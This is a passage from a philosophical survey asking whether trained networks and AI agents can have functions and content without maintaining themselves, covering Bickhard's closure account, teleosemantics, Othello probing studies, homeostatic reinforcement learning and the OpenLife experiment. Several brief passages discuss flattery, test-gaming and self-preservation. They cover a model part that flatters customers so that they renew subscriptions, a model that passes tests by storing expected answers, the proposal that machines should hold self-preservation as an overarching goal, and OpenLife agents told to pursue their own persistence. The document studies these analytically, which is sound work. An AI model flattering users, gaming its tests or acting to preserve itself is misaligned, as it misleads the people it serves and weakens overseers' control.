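The company may also be too small a system. Barandiaran and Almendros write that "No LLM is an island". A language model depends on everyone who wrote the text it learned from, poorly paid workers who sorted and labeled data, and a lot of energy and mining. They think this dependence is part of what the model is, not just its background. But closure requires dependence in both directions, and most people who wrote an encyclopedia article in 2010 don't need a language model to survive.

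Even if the company qualifies, it isn't clear that the attention head is like the nose. When the nose holds up glasses, it helps the person whose body grew it. The head's copying helps the company rather than the model the head belongs to, which needs nothing. The copying therefore has a function for the company, in the way that Bickhard thought a heart could serve a function for a parasite.

The glasses are a better comparison. The wearer's body didn't make them, so by the 2009 conditions they are only useful to it, like a pacemaker. But the nose has its second function only if opticians count as part of the system, and if they do, the system makes and repairs glasses. The glasses then seem to have a function too, as does a pacemaker wherever there are hospitals. This conclusion, which the 2009 paper doesn't draw, removes much of the distinction between the functional and the merely useful.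 Accepting it may still be the most natural way for the closure account to cover artifacts.

If training has left the model with a part that makes it flatter people, and flattered customers renew their subscriptions, that part helps maintain the company, which made it and keeps it. The part therefore has a function there even if the flattery leads customers to make bad decisions, which is an uncomfortable consequence. Adding the customers to the system doesn't help much, because the flattery is then good for one part of the system and bad for another. Bickhard could sensibly describe the flattering part as functional for the company and dysfunctional for the customers, but that gives no single answer to what it is for.

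Models also help produce other models. Developers sometimes have a large model write examples of good reasoning and then train a smaller one on them. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples for this purpose. If an induction head helps the large model write better examples, it may contribute to the smaller model's abilities while doing nothing for its own survival. Semen was difficult for the closure account for the same reason. Saborido and colleagues' answer for semen doesn't help here, because it requires the parent to pass on a self-maintaining organization, which the large model lacks.

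### Functions from use

In *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the parts of trained networks have no functions derived from people's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. The parts of a clock get their functions from a clockmaker who knows what each gear is for, whereas nobody planned the induction head. If intentions could give a network's parts their functions, the appeal to companies might be unnecessary.

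Later research complicates this argument. Researchers have since worked out what some attention heads do. If a head lacked a function only because nobody had the relevant beliefs about it, it might acquire one when someone understands it and decides to keep the model partly for that reason, even though nothing in the network has changed.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports Hurshman's argument and proposes a way around it. It starts with the whole system, which has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even though it learned by predicting words. A part of the chatbot then has the function of doing whatever it does to help answer them, whether or not anyone knows about the part.

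The proposal supports this with Roman concrete, which lasts remarkably well in seawater. Modern researchers discovered that certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand seawater, so the minerals had the function of forming the plates. It's a good example, but a selected-effects theorist can use it too. Roman builders presumably kept using the mixture because it lasted, and it lasted because of the plates.

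Cummins also defined a part's function by its contribution to something the whole can do, but his systems aren't supposed to do anything, whereas a deployed chatbot is *supposed* to answer questions. The proposal is also said to have an advantage over theories like Butlin's, which base functions on training history. People who study the insides of networks usually want to know why a model fails at its current job, and its training may have favored something else. This contrast is sharpest for a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually go on to train chatbots on human judgments of their answers, and Butlin can count that training too.

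However, a definition based on use assigns functions very easily. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the definition as stated gives the chatbot the function of writing them. A part that makes it refuse would fail to contribute to that function, even though it does what the company wanted, so we have to ask whose function it is, as with flattery.

The proposal is compatible with what Jaeger says about life. He thinks a machine's purposes come from an outside agent, and a deployment function is a purpose of that sort. A closure theorist could accept the proposal and add that the people who deploy the machine have purposes only because they are alive.

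### Two ways to get a name wrong

These views differ most clearly over malfunction, as two cases illustrate. In the first, engineers compress a model by rounding its weights, which damages the induction head so that it no longer copies names. In the second, the head is intact, but a user asks about "Professor Okonwko", and the head copies the misspelling into the reply. Few of these writers discuss such cases, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

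| View | The damaged head | The copied misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Malfunction, because training kept the head for copying | No malfunction |
| The 2009 conditions, with the network as the system | No function, so no malfunction | No malfunction |
| The 2009 conditions, with the company as the system | Dysfunction, if the head no longer helps the company | No dysfunction, as long as copying still helps the company overall |
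| Jaeger; Barandiaran and Almendros | A failure only by a standard that people impose | The same |
| Hurshman | The chatbot may fail its makers, but the head doesn't | The same |
| Deployment functions | Malfunction, if copying helped the chatbot do its job | Depends on how we describe the head's contribution |

The last entry raises the same problem as the frog. If the head contributes by repeating what came earlier, it worked properly even though the chatbot failed, but if it contributes by supplying the correct name, it malfunctioned. Both descriptions fit nearly every successful case, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" did for the frog. Butlin's verdict on the misspelling depends on a similar choice, because copying reduced the error in training when it led to the right next word. Whether the head also *represents* the name, rightly or wrongly, is a separate question.

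Under the 2026 definition, a part has a function if it contributes to the work of the whole, and the damaged head contributes nothing. Taken literally, the definition also implies that the head loses its function when it fails, as the original closure conditions implied for the stopped heart. On this proposal, a part malfunctions when it doesn't make its "characteristic" contribution, but that requires an account of what makes a contribution characteristic.

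This is easier for engineers than for doctors, who can't compare a patient's heart with an undamaged copy of it. Engineers can load the uncompressed file, run both versions on the same text and see exactly what the damaged head used to do. But that comparison uses the head's own past, or another copy of the head, as the standard, and the closure account was supposed to find the standard in how a system works now.

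## Whether a trained network can have content without maintaining itself, 1993 to 2026

An induction head that copies a misspelled name into a reply may be doing its job even though the reply is wrong. A separate question is whether anything in the network is *about* the professor and has her name wrong. Most writers in the self-maintenance tradition think not. Their reason concerns what it takes to make a mistake, so it would apply even if the network's parts had functions.

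### The argument from stakes

The parts of the argument run through Bickhard's work and later writing on life and mind. Put together, they go roughly like this:

1. A state has content only if it can be in error.
2. The error has to be an error for the system itself, not just by the standards of someone watching.
3. Nothing is an error for a system unless the system has something at stake, so that some outcomes are better for it than others.
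4. Only a system that maintains itself has anything at stake.
5. Trained networks don't maintain themselves.
6. So the states of a trained network have no content of their own.

The argument concerns content "of their own", meaning content that a network would have even if nobody interpreted it. A road sign, by contrast, has content because people use it to warn each other about bends. A network could have content in that way too, as it could have deployment functions.

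Selected-effects theorists accept that content requires the possibility of error. But "an error for the system" could mean either that the system can register the error or that the error violates the system's own standard. A migrating bird blown out to sea has gone wrong by its own standard, whether or not it notices. A spell checker registers a mismatch and underlines the word, but its standard came from its programmers. Registering a mismatch doesn't seem to require a stake, so the third premise is plausible only if "an error for the system" means an error by the system's own standard.

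That premise has to mean that standards of correctness exist only in systems that can do well or badly overall, which is close to what Bickhard thought. It can't mean that every error does harm either, because someone who miscounts the windows in a photograph is wrong even if nothing depends on the number.

### What Bickhard thought machines lacked

In 1993 Bickhard argued that nobody could build a machine with genuine representations without understanding what representation is, and that designers were relying on encodings. A programmer might store the word "apple" in a computer's memory and know what it stood for, but nothing in the computer did. Bickhard still left room for genuine representation in machines that pursued goals by acting on their surroundings and could register their failures.

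In 1995 Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen published *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, which criticized the leading projects of the time, including neural networks and Cyc, an attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Unlike Cyc, a neural network learned its categories from examples. But a typical network of that period only sorted inputs, so in Bickhard's later terms it had contact without content. A trainer teaching it to recognize tanks already knew which pictures showed tanks and supplied the right answers. After training, the network could not detect that it had misclassified a truck as a tank, because its answers had no effect on what it received next.

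So these networks lacked interaction, and on the theory of function that Bickhard published in 1993, they also lacked any stake in how an interaction turned out. Engineers can supply interaction by letting a network's outputs affect its later inputs, but that alone doesn't give the network a stake in the outcome.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, base their argument mainly on whether a system has a stake in its own survival. Their main target is the claim that a computer could be conscious, but they also adopt Bickhard's account of representation. In their view, cameras and wheels don't give a robot an interest in its own survival, because it has no metabolism. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat.

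They support this with a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons were alive and received signals from the robot's sensors, but the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that it lacked the metabolic organization of a whole animal. That may be so, but neurons in a dish also lack the structure of a brain and everything a rat learns, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

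Bishop and Nasuto also say that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect if it doesn't. This test has the same problem that Bickhard's had with the drug user and the salmon. If a woman misreads a timetable and misses a train that then crashes, her mistaken belief counts as correct because acting on it kept her alive.

### A prediction, an answer and a failed test

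Bickhard's five requirements for a theory of representation, from system-detectable error to emergence, don't mention a stake, so they can be used to check what, if anything, a network lacks besides a stake.

The training program usually measures a language model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. This kind of training is closer to what Bickhard wanted than the training of networks in 1995 was, because the text supplies the answer and no teacher has to know it.

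But the program detects the error, not the model, so the system meets the requirement of detectable error only if it includes the program. Much like a person reading a novel, the model also does nothing that could change which word comes next, although the person can stop reading. The model anticipates a text rather than its own interactions.

Suppose someone asks a trained model for the capital of Australia, it answers "Sydney", and the conversation ends. Its internal states affected the answer, but it received no feedback that could reveal the mistake. A model that writes out its reasoning first does a little better. It may write that the parliament meets in Canberra, detect the conflict and change its answer. But it is still only comparing its own outputs, so it won't detect a mistake that it makes consistently.

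Suppose the same model works as an agent that can run code. It writes a function that counts the days between two dates but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. It then writes a test that passes only if the function returns one day between February 28 and March 1, 1900. The function returns two. The agent reads the result, adds the rule about century years, runs the test again and moves on to its next task.

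This agent detected an error without an outside observer by comparing the number it expected with the number it got, and the difference changed what it did. The hardest requirement is that content be internal. The words "one day" in the test look like an encoding, because they get their meaning from English. But the agent was also prepared to move on if the test passed and revise the function if it failed. Moving on presupposes that the function works, much as the bacterium's swimming presupposes that there is more sugar ahead. If the bacterium meets the requirement, the agent seems to meet it too.

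| Requirement | Predicting a word in training | A frozen model that answers once | An agent that runs a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-detectable error | Only if the system includes the training program | No | Yes |
| Accessible content | Yes, through changes to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Comparability | Only with the text, and only by the program | No | Yes, with the test result |
| Internally related content | Doubtful, since the model isn't anticipating its own actions | Doubtful | Yes, if the bacterium meets it |
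| Emergence | Probably, since the weights began as random numbers | Probably | Probably |

So the agent lacks only a stake. Bickhard could say that the failed test is just a difference, like a river being higher this year than last, because the agent is no worse off for it. The model that answers once also lacks feedback, and a stake wouldn't supply it. Even an animal, which has a stake, couldn't detect its errors if it never received feedback.

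The weights may be identical in both cases, which suggests that, on Bickhard's view, the whole agent would do the representing rather than the model inside it. In a 2026 blog post, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what has content in such a system. They consider the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, and the loop of tool use over time, but don't choose among these options.

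Training also shaped the agent's response to the failed test. Developers train models on programming tasks and reward them when the code works, so a model that revises faulty code does better than one that ignores the failure. If that history can make the failure count as an error, the agent doesn't need a stake in the outcome for it to be one.

### Content from training

Many people who deny that language models represent the world have a different complaint, that the models lack a connection to the things their words are about. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with two castaways on neighboring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and replies to them itself. Its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing, since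 it knows only the signals. The octopus is alive and has plenty at stake, so the problem must be that it lacks some connection to coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can have the right connection to the world. Drawing on teleosemantics, they require that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that selection or learning have given it the function of carrying that information.

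Models meet the information condition indirectly, through text written by people who have dealt with the world. Most people also know about enriched uranium from what others have said, and their thoughts are still about uranium. The function condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task in initial training is only to predict text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the later training on human judgments that turns a language model into a chatbot. If the people who rate the answers prefer accurate ones, training will tend to preserve internal states that help the model answer accurately. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, and they misrepresent when the model gets something wrong. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to hold, just as sperm have the function of reaching an egg even though most never do.

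They argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough by itself in some areas. People can describe the same situation in an enormous number of ways. A network could store these descriptions one by one, but it needs much less capacity to track the situation and predict from it what people are likely to write. Training therefore favors states that track the situation, even though it scores only the words.

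In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that selection must favor a state because the information it carries helps the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". This fits animals better than networks. A network with a useless internal state doesn't perish; the training program changes some of its weights. Developers do discard whole models that perform badly, but most of the selection happens through adjustments to individual weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière would do better to say that the *state* persists because of what it contributes to the task.

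Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that the function of a pattern of weights depends on how it helped to reduce training error. They note that mutations are random while training adjusts weights towards lower error, but they think the difference is irrelevant because natural selection and training both create "a clear sense of a goal". Natural selection has no goal, so this is a poor reason, but they could appeal to Wright's "because" instead.

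### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for such states comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the current color of the discs, and a list of past moves doesn't show that directly.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of a board, but it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, or about one square per board.

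This doesn't yet show that the network itself keeps track of the board. Its activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So the researchers edited the activity until the probe's output gave a different color for a chosen disc. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. A network trained on games that began with only three of Othello's four possible opening moves also did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

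Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's record of each square has a simpler form if you describe the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. These labels aren't just the researchers' own, as a skeptic might say, because the Othello network's parts constrain one another. If you swapped "mine" and "yours" throughout, its predictions would be legal moves for the wrong player. Bishop and Nasuto make a point like the skeptic's about a logic gate, which has no such constraint. The gate puts out 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true" and "or" if 5 volts means "false", and nothing in the gate determines which.

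These experiments show that the network has information about the board and uses it, but they don't test the claim about history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. They say that its states would have no content, at least at first. But the probe and the edits would give exactly the same results on such a duplicate of the Othello network. The historical half of their case therefore has to rest on what we know about training.

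Another experiment by Nanda and colleagues gives a better view of training. They taught a small network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it memorized the examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After much more training, it had a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers around a circle and adding the angles. It then lost the memorized answers. One way of doing the task displaced another within a single network, which is about as close as training comes to visible selection. But the network worked with numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that training can produce content about the physical world.

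In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein mention some less favorable findings. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. That makes the network look less like a person thinking about the game, but the rules still start from the state of the board, so they don't count against the claim that the network represents it. A more damaging finding, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, is that networks trained on street directions could give good directions even though the maps implied by their answers were incoherent. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has an accurate inner map, and researchers have to look inside each network to find out whether it does.

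### The world or what people say about it

Othello is also an unusually convenient example. The games behind the 1.7 percent figure came from a program that picked legal moves at random, so the network had no actual discs to represent. It tracked a state of that program, which lay behind the lists of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have stricter rules than most of what people write about.

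*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that, for ordinary language, the difficulty is to show that a model's functions involve the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that teleosemantics instead implies that a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together after the first stage of training. Later training redirects those states toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a model's training gets its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee, not systems that are rewarded in training for suitable language.

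The comparison with uranium shows that information can reach a model through other people, but it doesn't answer this challenge, which is about what training rewarded. Suppose most raters believe the myth that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds. They will prefer answers that repeat it, and training will favor whatever states produce those answers. These states survive because they matched the raters' beliefs, not the facts about goldfish.

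However, a person's deciding on the reward can't be enough to make a state represent that person's beliefs. A guide dog's trainer gives it a treat when the trainer *believes* that it has stopped at a curb, but nobody would say that the dog represents the trainer's beliefs. Curbs and beliefs about curbs nearly always go together in its training, and the dog responds to the curb. A model is a harder case because its input is only text, not goldfish or raters. It has the frog's problem with one more candidate, since its states could be about the facts, what people believe or what people write, and training on ratings often doesn't separate these.

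Some kinds of training separate success from people's expectations of it. When developers reward a model because its code runs correctly, the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone expected the code to work. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent robot models, in which some internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about a physical result. The ICML paper's conclusion therefore seems too general if it covers these systems. Still, a model might pass its tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and training would then favor states that track the tests rather than the task.

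The ICML paper also claims that a system can understand things competently without representing the world. If that is right, someone could accept that a chatbot's states are about human beliefs without expecting its answers to be worse.

### Persistence as one source among several

In Nicholas Shea's theory, self-maintenance can help ground content but isn't necessary for it. His 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* bases content on task functions. Roughly, producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the system does so robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and there is a suitable explanation of why it does so. That explanation may be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design.

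A state then gets its content from how it helps the system perform the task. It may correlate with something in the world, or several states may be related to one another in the same way as things in the world, like points on a map. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that could read the locations of cities from the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of language models. By itself, this shows only that the activity contains the information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a matching structure gives a model content only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. If researchers moved Lyon next to Berlin on the model's internal map and the model began to give short travel times between them, that would be good evidence that it uses the map to answer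 questions about travel.

Because survival is on Shea's list, he can say that Swampman's states gain content once they have helped to keep Swampman alive for a while. Because learning is also on the list, he doesn't need to show that a trained network has anything at stake. Someone who accepts the argument from stakes will ask why these sources belong on the same list. In animals they are usually connected. A rat can learn from food because its ancestors survived better when they did, and the food keeps the rat alive now. Perhaps learning creates standards only because it helps a living thing survive, in which case training a network would create none.

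Shea's best answer is that the sources play similar roles in explanations. When a system reaches some outcome by many routes, and does so because of the outcome's past consequences, its success or failure needs explaining. The agent's function failed the test because the agent had treated 1900 as a leap year. If a human programmer had made the same mistake, the explanation would be the same, and it wouldn't mention the programmer's need to stay alive. A critic who insists that the agent's "mistake" is only a cause of the wrong output needs to say what the explanation leaves out, other than the stake itself.

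### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Tiago Rama look for a source of norms in self-sustaining habits of action. People who always reach for a light switch on the left of the door strengthen the habit each time they do it, and the habit weakens if they stop. Like a flame, the habit lasts only through its own activity, but it maintains a way of behaving rather than a body. The habit presupposes a switch on the left, so when someone reaches there in an unfamiliar hotel room and finds a bare wall, the failure is an error by the habit's own standard.

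In 2014 Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert showed how this could work in a simulated robot. Each time the robot made a movement, its controller made that movement more likely in similar situations, while movements it didn't repeat faded. As a result, some patterns of behavior sustained themselves. The robot had no metabolism, so if habits are enough for norms, the premise that only self-maintaining systems have a stake either is false or has to cover systems that maintain only their behavior.

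A frozen language model doesn't qualify, because using it leaves its weights unchanged. An agent that keeps notes between tasks comes closer. Suppose it writes itself a reminder to run the tests before changing any code, renews the reminder whenever it proves useful, and deletes notes it hasn't used for a month. The routine then persists because the agent keeps following it. It could also fail in a way the agent can detect, for example if a project has no tests to run.

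Some habits, such as nail-biting or the vigilance of someone with panic disorder, sustain themselves without doing any good. If the norm is only that a habit should continue, both are going well. Barandiaran has long held that habits support and constrain one another in a larger web, so a habit could count as bad if it disrupted the rest. Nail-biting could then count as bad in a person whose other habits suffer from it. But this makes the norm depend on how many habits a system has and how closely they fit together, and an agent with three notes barely has such a web.

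### One norm for hearts and another for beliefs

A pluralist can accept that self-maintenance explains what hearts are for and that training history explains what a network's states are about. An animal's organs can then have functions because of what they do for it now, and the failed test can be an error because of how training shaped the agent. The pluralist denies that a system must have something at stake to make an error, and holds that being wrong and faring badly are different kinds of failure, since the woman who missed her train fared well because she was wrong.

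Pluralism loses some of the original appeal of explaining content through function. Millikan could say that a false belief is a failure of the same general kind as a stopped heart. A pluralist needs some other reason to say that both fail to meet a norm. Pluralism also has trouble with a lion that comes into existence by chance. The lion's heart is for pumping from the start, but if content comes only from a history of selection or learning, nothing in its brain is about a gazelle when it sees one and gives chase.

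The pluralist could avoid that result by allowing either history or self-maintenance to give a state content, but then the two may conflict. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains almost no energy. A rat that has learned to press a lever for it expects something sweet and gets it, so the expectation is right by the standard of its learning. If the standard is whether pressing the lever helps to keep the rat alive, the expectation is wrong every time. A network that doesn't maintain itself lacks the second standard, so in this respect the content of its states would be more definite than a rat's.

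## Artificial systems built to maintain themselves, 2019 to 2026

A trained network doesn't maintain itself, but it could be part of a machine that does. To meet the three closure conditions, the machine would have to produce and maintain some of its own parts, and those parts would have to help keep it in existence, each in a different way. Such a machine is hard to build, so most projects have started with an easier one that can run low on a resource.

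In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) think an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body's state within limits compatible with life. They propose using soft robotics to build machines that work on the same principle, and expect these machines to have something equivalent to feelings. But a programmer can give a machine the goal of keeping some quantity within limits even if failing to do so has no effect on the machine.

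### Hunger in a simulator

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what to reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe an alternative that ties the reward to the agent's internal state. The designer picks some internal variables, such as energy and water, and an ideal value for each. The agent's *drive*, d(H), measures how far its internal state H is from those values, and the reward is the reduction in drive. If eating changes the state from H₁ to H₂, the reward is d(H₁) − d(H₂), which is positive when the agent is hungry and negative when it is full.

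*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents that learn this way balance their diets as animals do. It simulated a four-legged animal in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. The animal had a red and a blue nutrient level, each ideally at zero. In the basic version, both levels fell by 0.00015 every twentieth of a second, and eating a ball raised the level of the same color by 0.1, which offset about 33 seconds of decline. If either level went below −1 or above 1, the animal "died" and the episode ended. An animal that started with both levels at zero and never ate would last about five and a half minutes.

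The drive was the sum of the squares of the red and blue levels, and the reward was 100 times the fall in the drive, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. Suppose red is at −0.5 and blue is at zero. A red ball raises red to −0.4, which reduces the drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns 9 points before penalties. If both levels are already at zero, the animal loses 1 point by eating the same ball. The animal learned to walk because it had to reach the food, although walking itself earned no reward.

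After training, the researchers fixed the network's weights and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, usually an unbalanced one. How much the animal then ate depended on its metabolism. If the nutrients were independent, it generally came about as close to a balanced diet as the mixture allowed. If a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other, it overate one by as much as it fell short on the other. If only one nutrient mattered, it ate enough of that one regardless of the other. Biologists have seen all three patterns in locusts.

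The animals with independent nutrients sometimes ate far too much red when the food was mostly red. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that the animals kept going for blue balls because these had supplied blue nutrient during training. This looks like a false anticipation on Bickhard's account, but training explains it without appeal to need, since going for blue balls had earned rewards.

Yoshida and colleagues call the nutrients "entirely hypothetical", and the animal's legs work just as well when nutrient levels are at −0.9 as when they are at zero. When an animal dies in training, the program starts another episode and continues training the same network. Foraging does keep an episode going, so the animal meets the first condition within the simulation. It fails the other two because it never makes or repairs any of its parts.

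Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, want agents to be vulnerable, meaning that a poor internal state makes it harder for them to recover. Energy in one of their simulations is still a number, but it affects what an agent can do, because an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it.

A simpler simulation in the same paper shows that the reward can conflict with an agent's own survival. Only one of the two agents has food, and at each step it can either eat or feed its partner. The episode ends for both if either one stays low on energy for ten consecutive steps, so the agent with food can last only by sharing. Yet when its reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared, and the episodes stayed short. Letting it observe its partner's energy didn't help. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the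 partner's drive to its own.

### A network that adjusts its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticize earlier designers for telling systems to keep "arbitrary values" within range and then calling those values homeostatic. Their own network sorts images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lower its learning rate, which is how much each example changes its weights, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the system can accept or reject this effect by trying both rates on images it has recently seen and keeping whichever gives more accurate answers.

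The researchers then repeatedly swapped labels, so that images of a 0 might be relabeled as 9s. An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the other network when there were no swaps. With 500 swaps in every pass through the images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the other network kept improving.

The learning rate is more than a label, because it controls how the network learns. But the network doesn't need it in order to exist. If the rate fell to zero, the network would keep sorting digits with the weights it had.

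The network is also less vulnerable than Man and colleagues suggest. In their published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network assigns, so a network that misidentifies a digit can't be wrong about how the digit will affect it, as they say it can. If it takes a 7 for a 2, the 7 lowers the learning rate just as a real 2 would.

The network's weights help determine its learning rate, which affects the weights. The case that it meets the three conditions is therefore about as strong as the case for the attention heads during training. The same objection applies, because the training program maintains the weights.

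### A robot that orders its own legs

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Some people who doubt that AI could be conscious add that AI systems aren't autopoietic, or self-producing. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires self-production, but argues that an AI system could have it anyway. He describes an imaginary robot in stages:

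1. The robot runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it falls apart.
2. When it detects a fault in a part, such as its left leg, it orders a replacement, scans the delivery and installs the new part. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two while it waits.
3. A plastic shell separates it from its surroundings. Sensors inside detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged pieces.
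4. Some deliveries are fakes that would ruin the robot, and it has to recognize and reject them.

The robot's charge has real consequences, because the robot falls to pieces if it stays in the dark. Its parts help to maintain it in different ways, so it clearly meets the first condition. It is harder to say whether the robot produces its parts, since a factory makes the legs.

Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on outside supplies, including vitamins and amino acids that their bodies can't make. He adds that the robot could assemble a leg from three pieces. The comparison with vitamins partly holds, because some vitamins help enzymes work and come through the reaction intact, which makes them constraints that the body gets almost ready-made. But the body builds the enzymes itself, while the robot gets every part from somebody else.

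The robot may still qualify under Montévil and Mossio's definition. If it has two arms that can reattach each other, each arm depends directly on the other, because an arm works only when attached and the other arm carries out the last step in attaching it. The two arms therefore seem to form a closed set, even though a factory made both. If this standard is too weak, the definition needs to specify how much of a part the system has to produce. Whether the robot meets the third condition depends on the same question, because that condition also concerns parts that the system produces.

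Schwitzgebel concludes that self-production is a functional concept that doesn't require biological materials. His example supports this conclusion but doesn't show that any existing machine produces itself. He also suggests that a case could be made for his desktop computer, which repels viruses and sometimes prompts him to replace its parts. That case is much weaker, because the computer depends on an owner who wants it to work, much as a language model depends on a company.

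### Six agents with bills to pay

A language model does nothing between calls. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) report in *From Text to Life* that many people consider self-sustaining digital agents out of reach. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build some in *OpenLife*, running six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. Each agent combined a language model with a memory, files describing its policies and identity, and programs that woke it on a schedule. It could write, post online, run code and try to sell things.

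Every call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and running out of money counted as death. To persist, an agent had to spend less than it earned. The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. From May 9, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. OpenLife's first income came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays compiled by the first agent, sami.

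Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' limited ability to direct their own work, as well as online phone verification and tests that confirm a user is human, which keep agents from acting on their own. More capable models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could earn now.

The researchers also measured how often the agents acted without prompting. They counted a message on the chat service Discord as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Of about 10,500 messages, few of the early ones were spontaneous, but most of the later ones were. But the agents had originally been instructed not to pursue self-preservation and told that they had "no independent goals". In late April, the researchers removed this text and told the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge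 that they can't separate the effect of the new instructions from anything that emerged by itself.

Another measure compared what the agents wrote when nobody had messaged them. In early April their writing was hardly distinguishable, but by mid-May each agent had fairly distinct concerns. They remained alike in conversation on Discord. Neither measure shows that an agent maintains itself, because an agent could write spontaneously about its own concerns and still run out of money.

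The budget is partly a label and partly a real flow. Companies charge for calls to most of these models, and the calls stop if nobody pays. But one agent, nyx, used a model on a local machine, where a charge to its budget needn't correspond to anyone's bill. The researchers also set the rule for "death", and they changed it when the agents couldn't earn enough. Unlike a starved bacterium, an agent that ran out of money could resume from its files if someone topped up the account.

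The best candidates for functional parts are the files that the agents write for themselves. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night only to go back to sleep. Each waking cost a few cents, and together they used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it. Suppose an agent writes itself a note to sleep longer. The note saves money, the money keeps the agent running, and the agent keeps the note up to date. Other notes might help it avoid scams or find customers. As long as the agent's persistence depends on its budget, these notes plausibly meet all three conditions.

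But the notes can't maintain the model that reads them or the servers. Similarly, the belief and the vigilance in panic disorder sustain each other but depend on a brain that neither of them makes. If the system also includes everyone who maintains the servers, then that larger system maintains itself, rather than the agent. Masumori and colleagues say they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

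### Simulated need and real need

On one reading of all these projects, simulated need is not real need, just as simulated fuel is not real fuel. When a plane in a flight simulator runs out of fuel and crashes, the simulator keeps running. On this reading, Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animal is never hungry, because nothing real is in danger when its red level falls.

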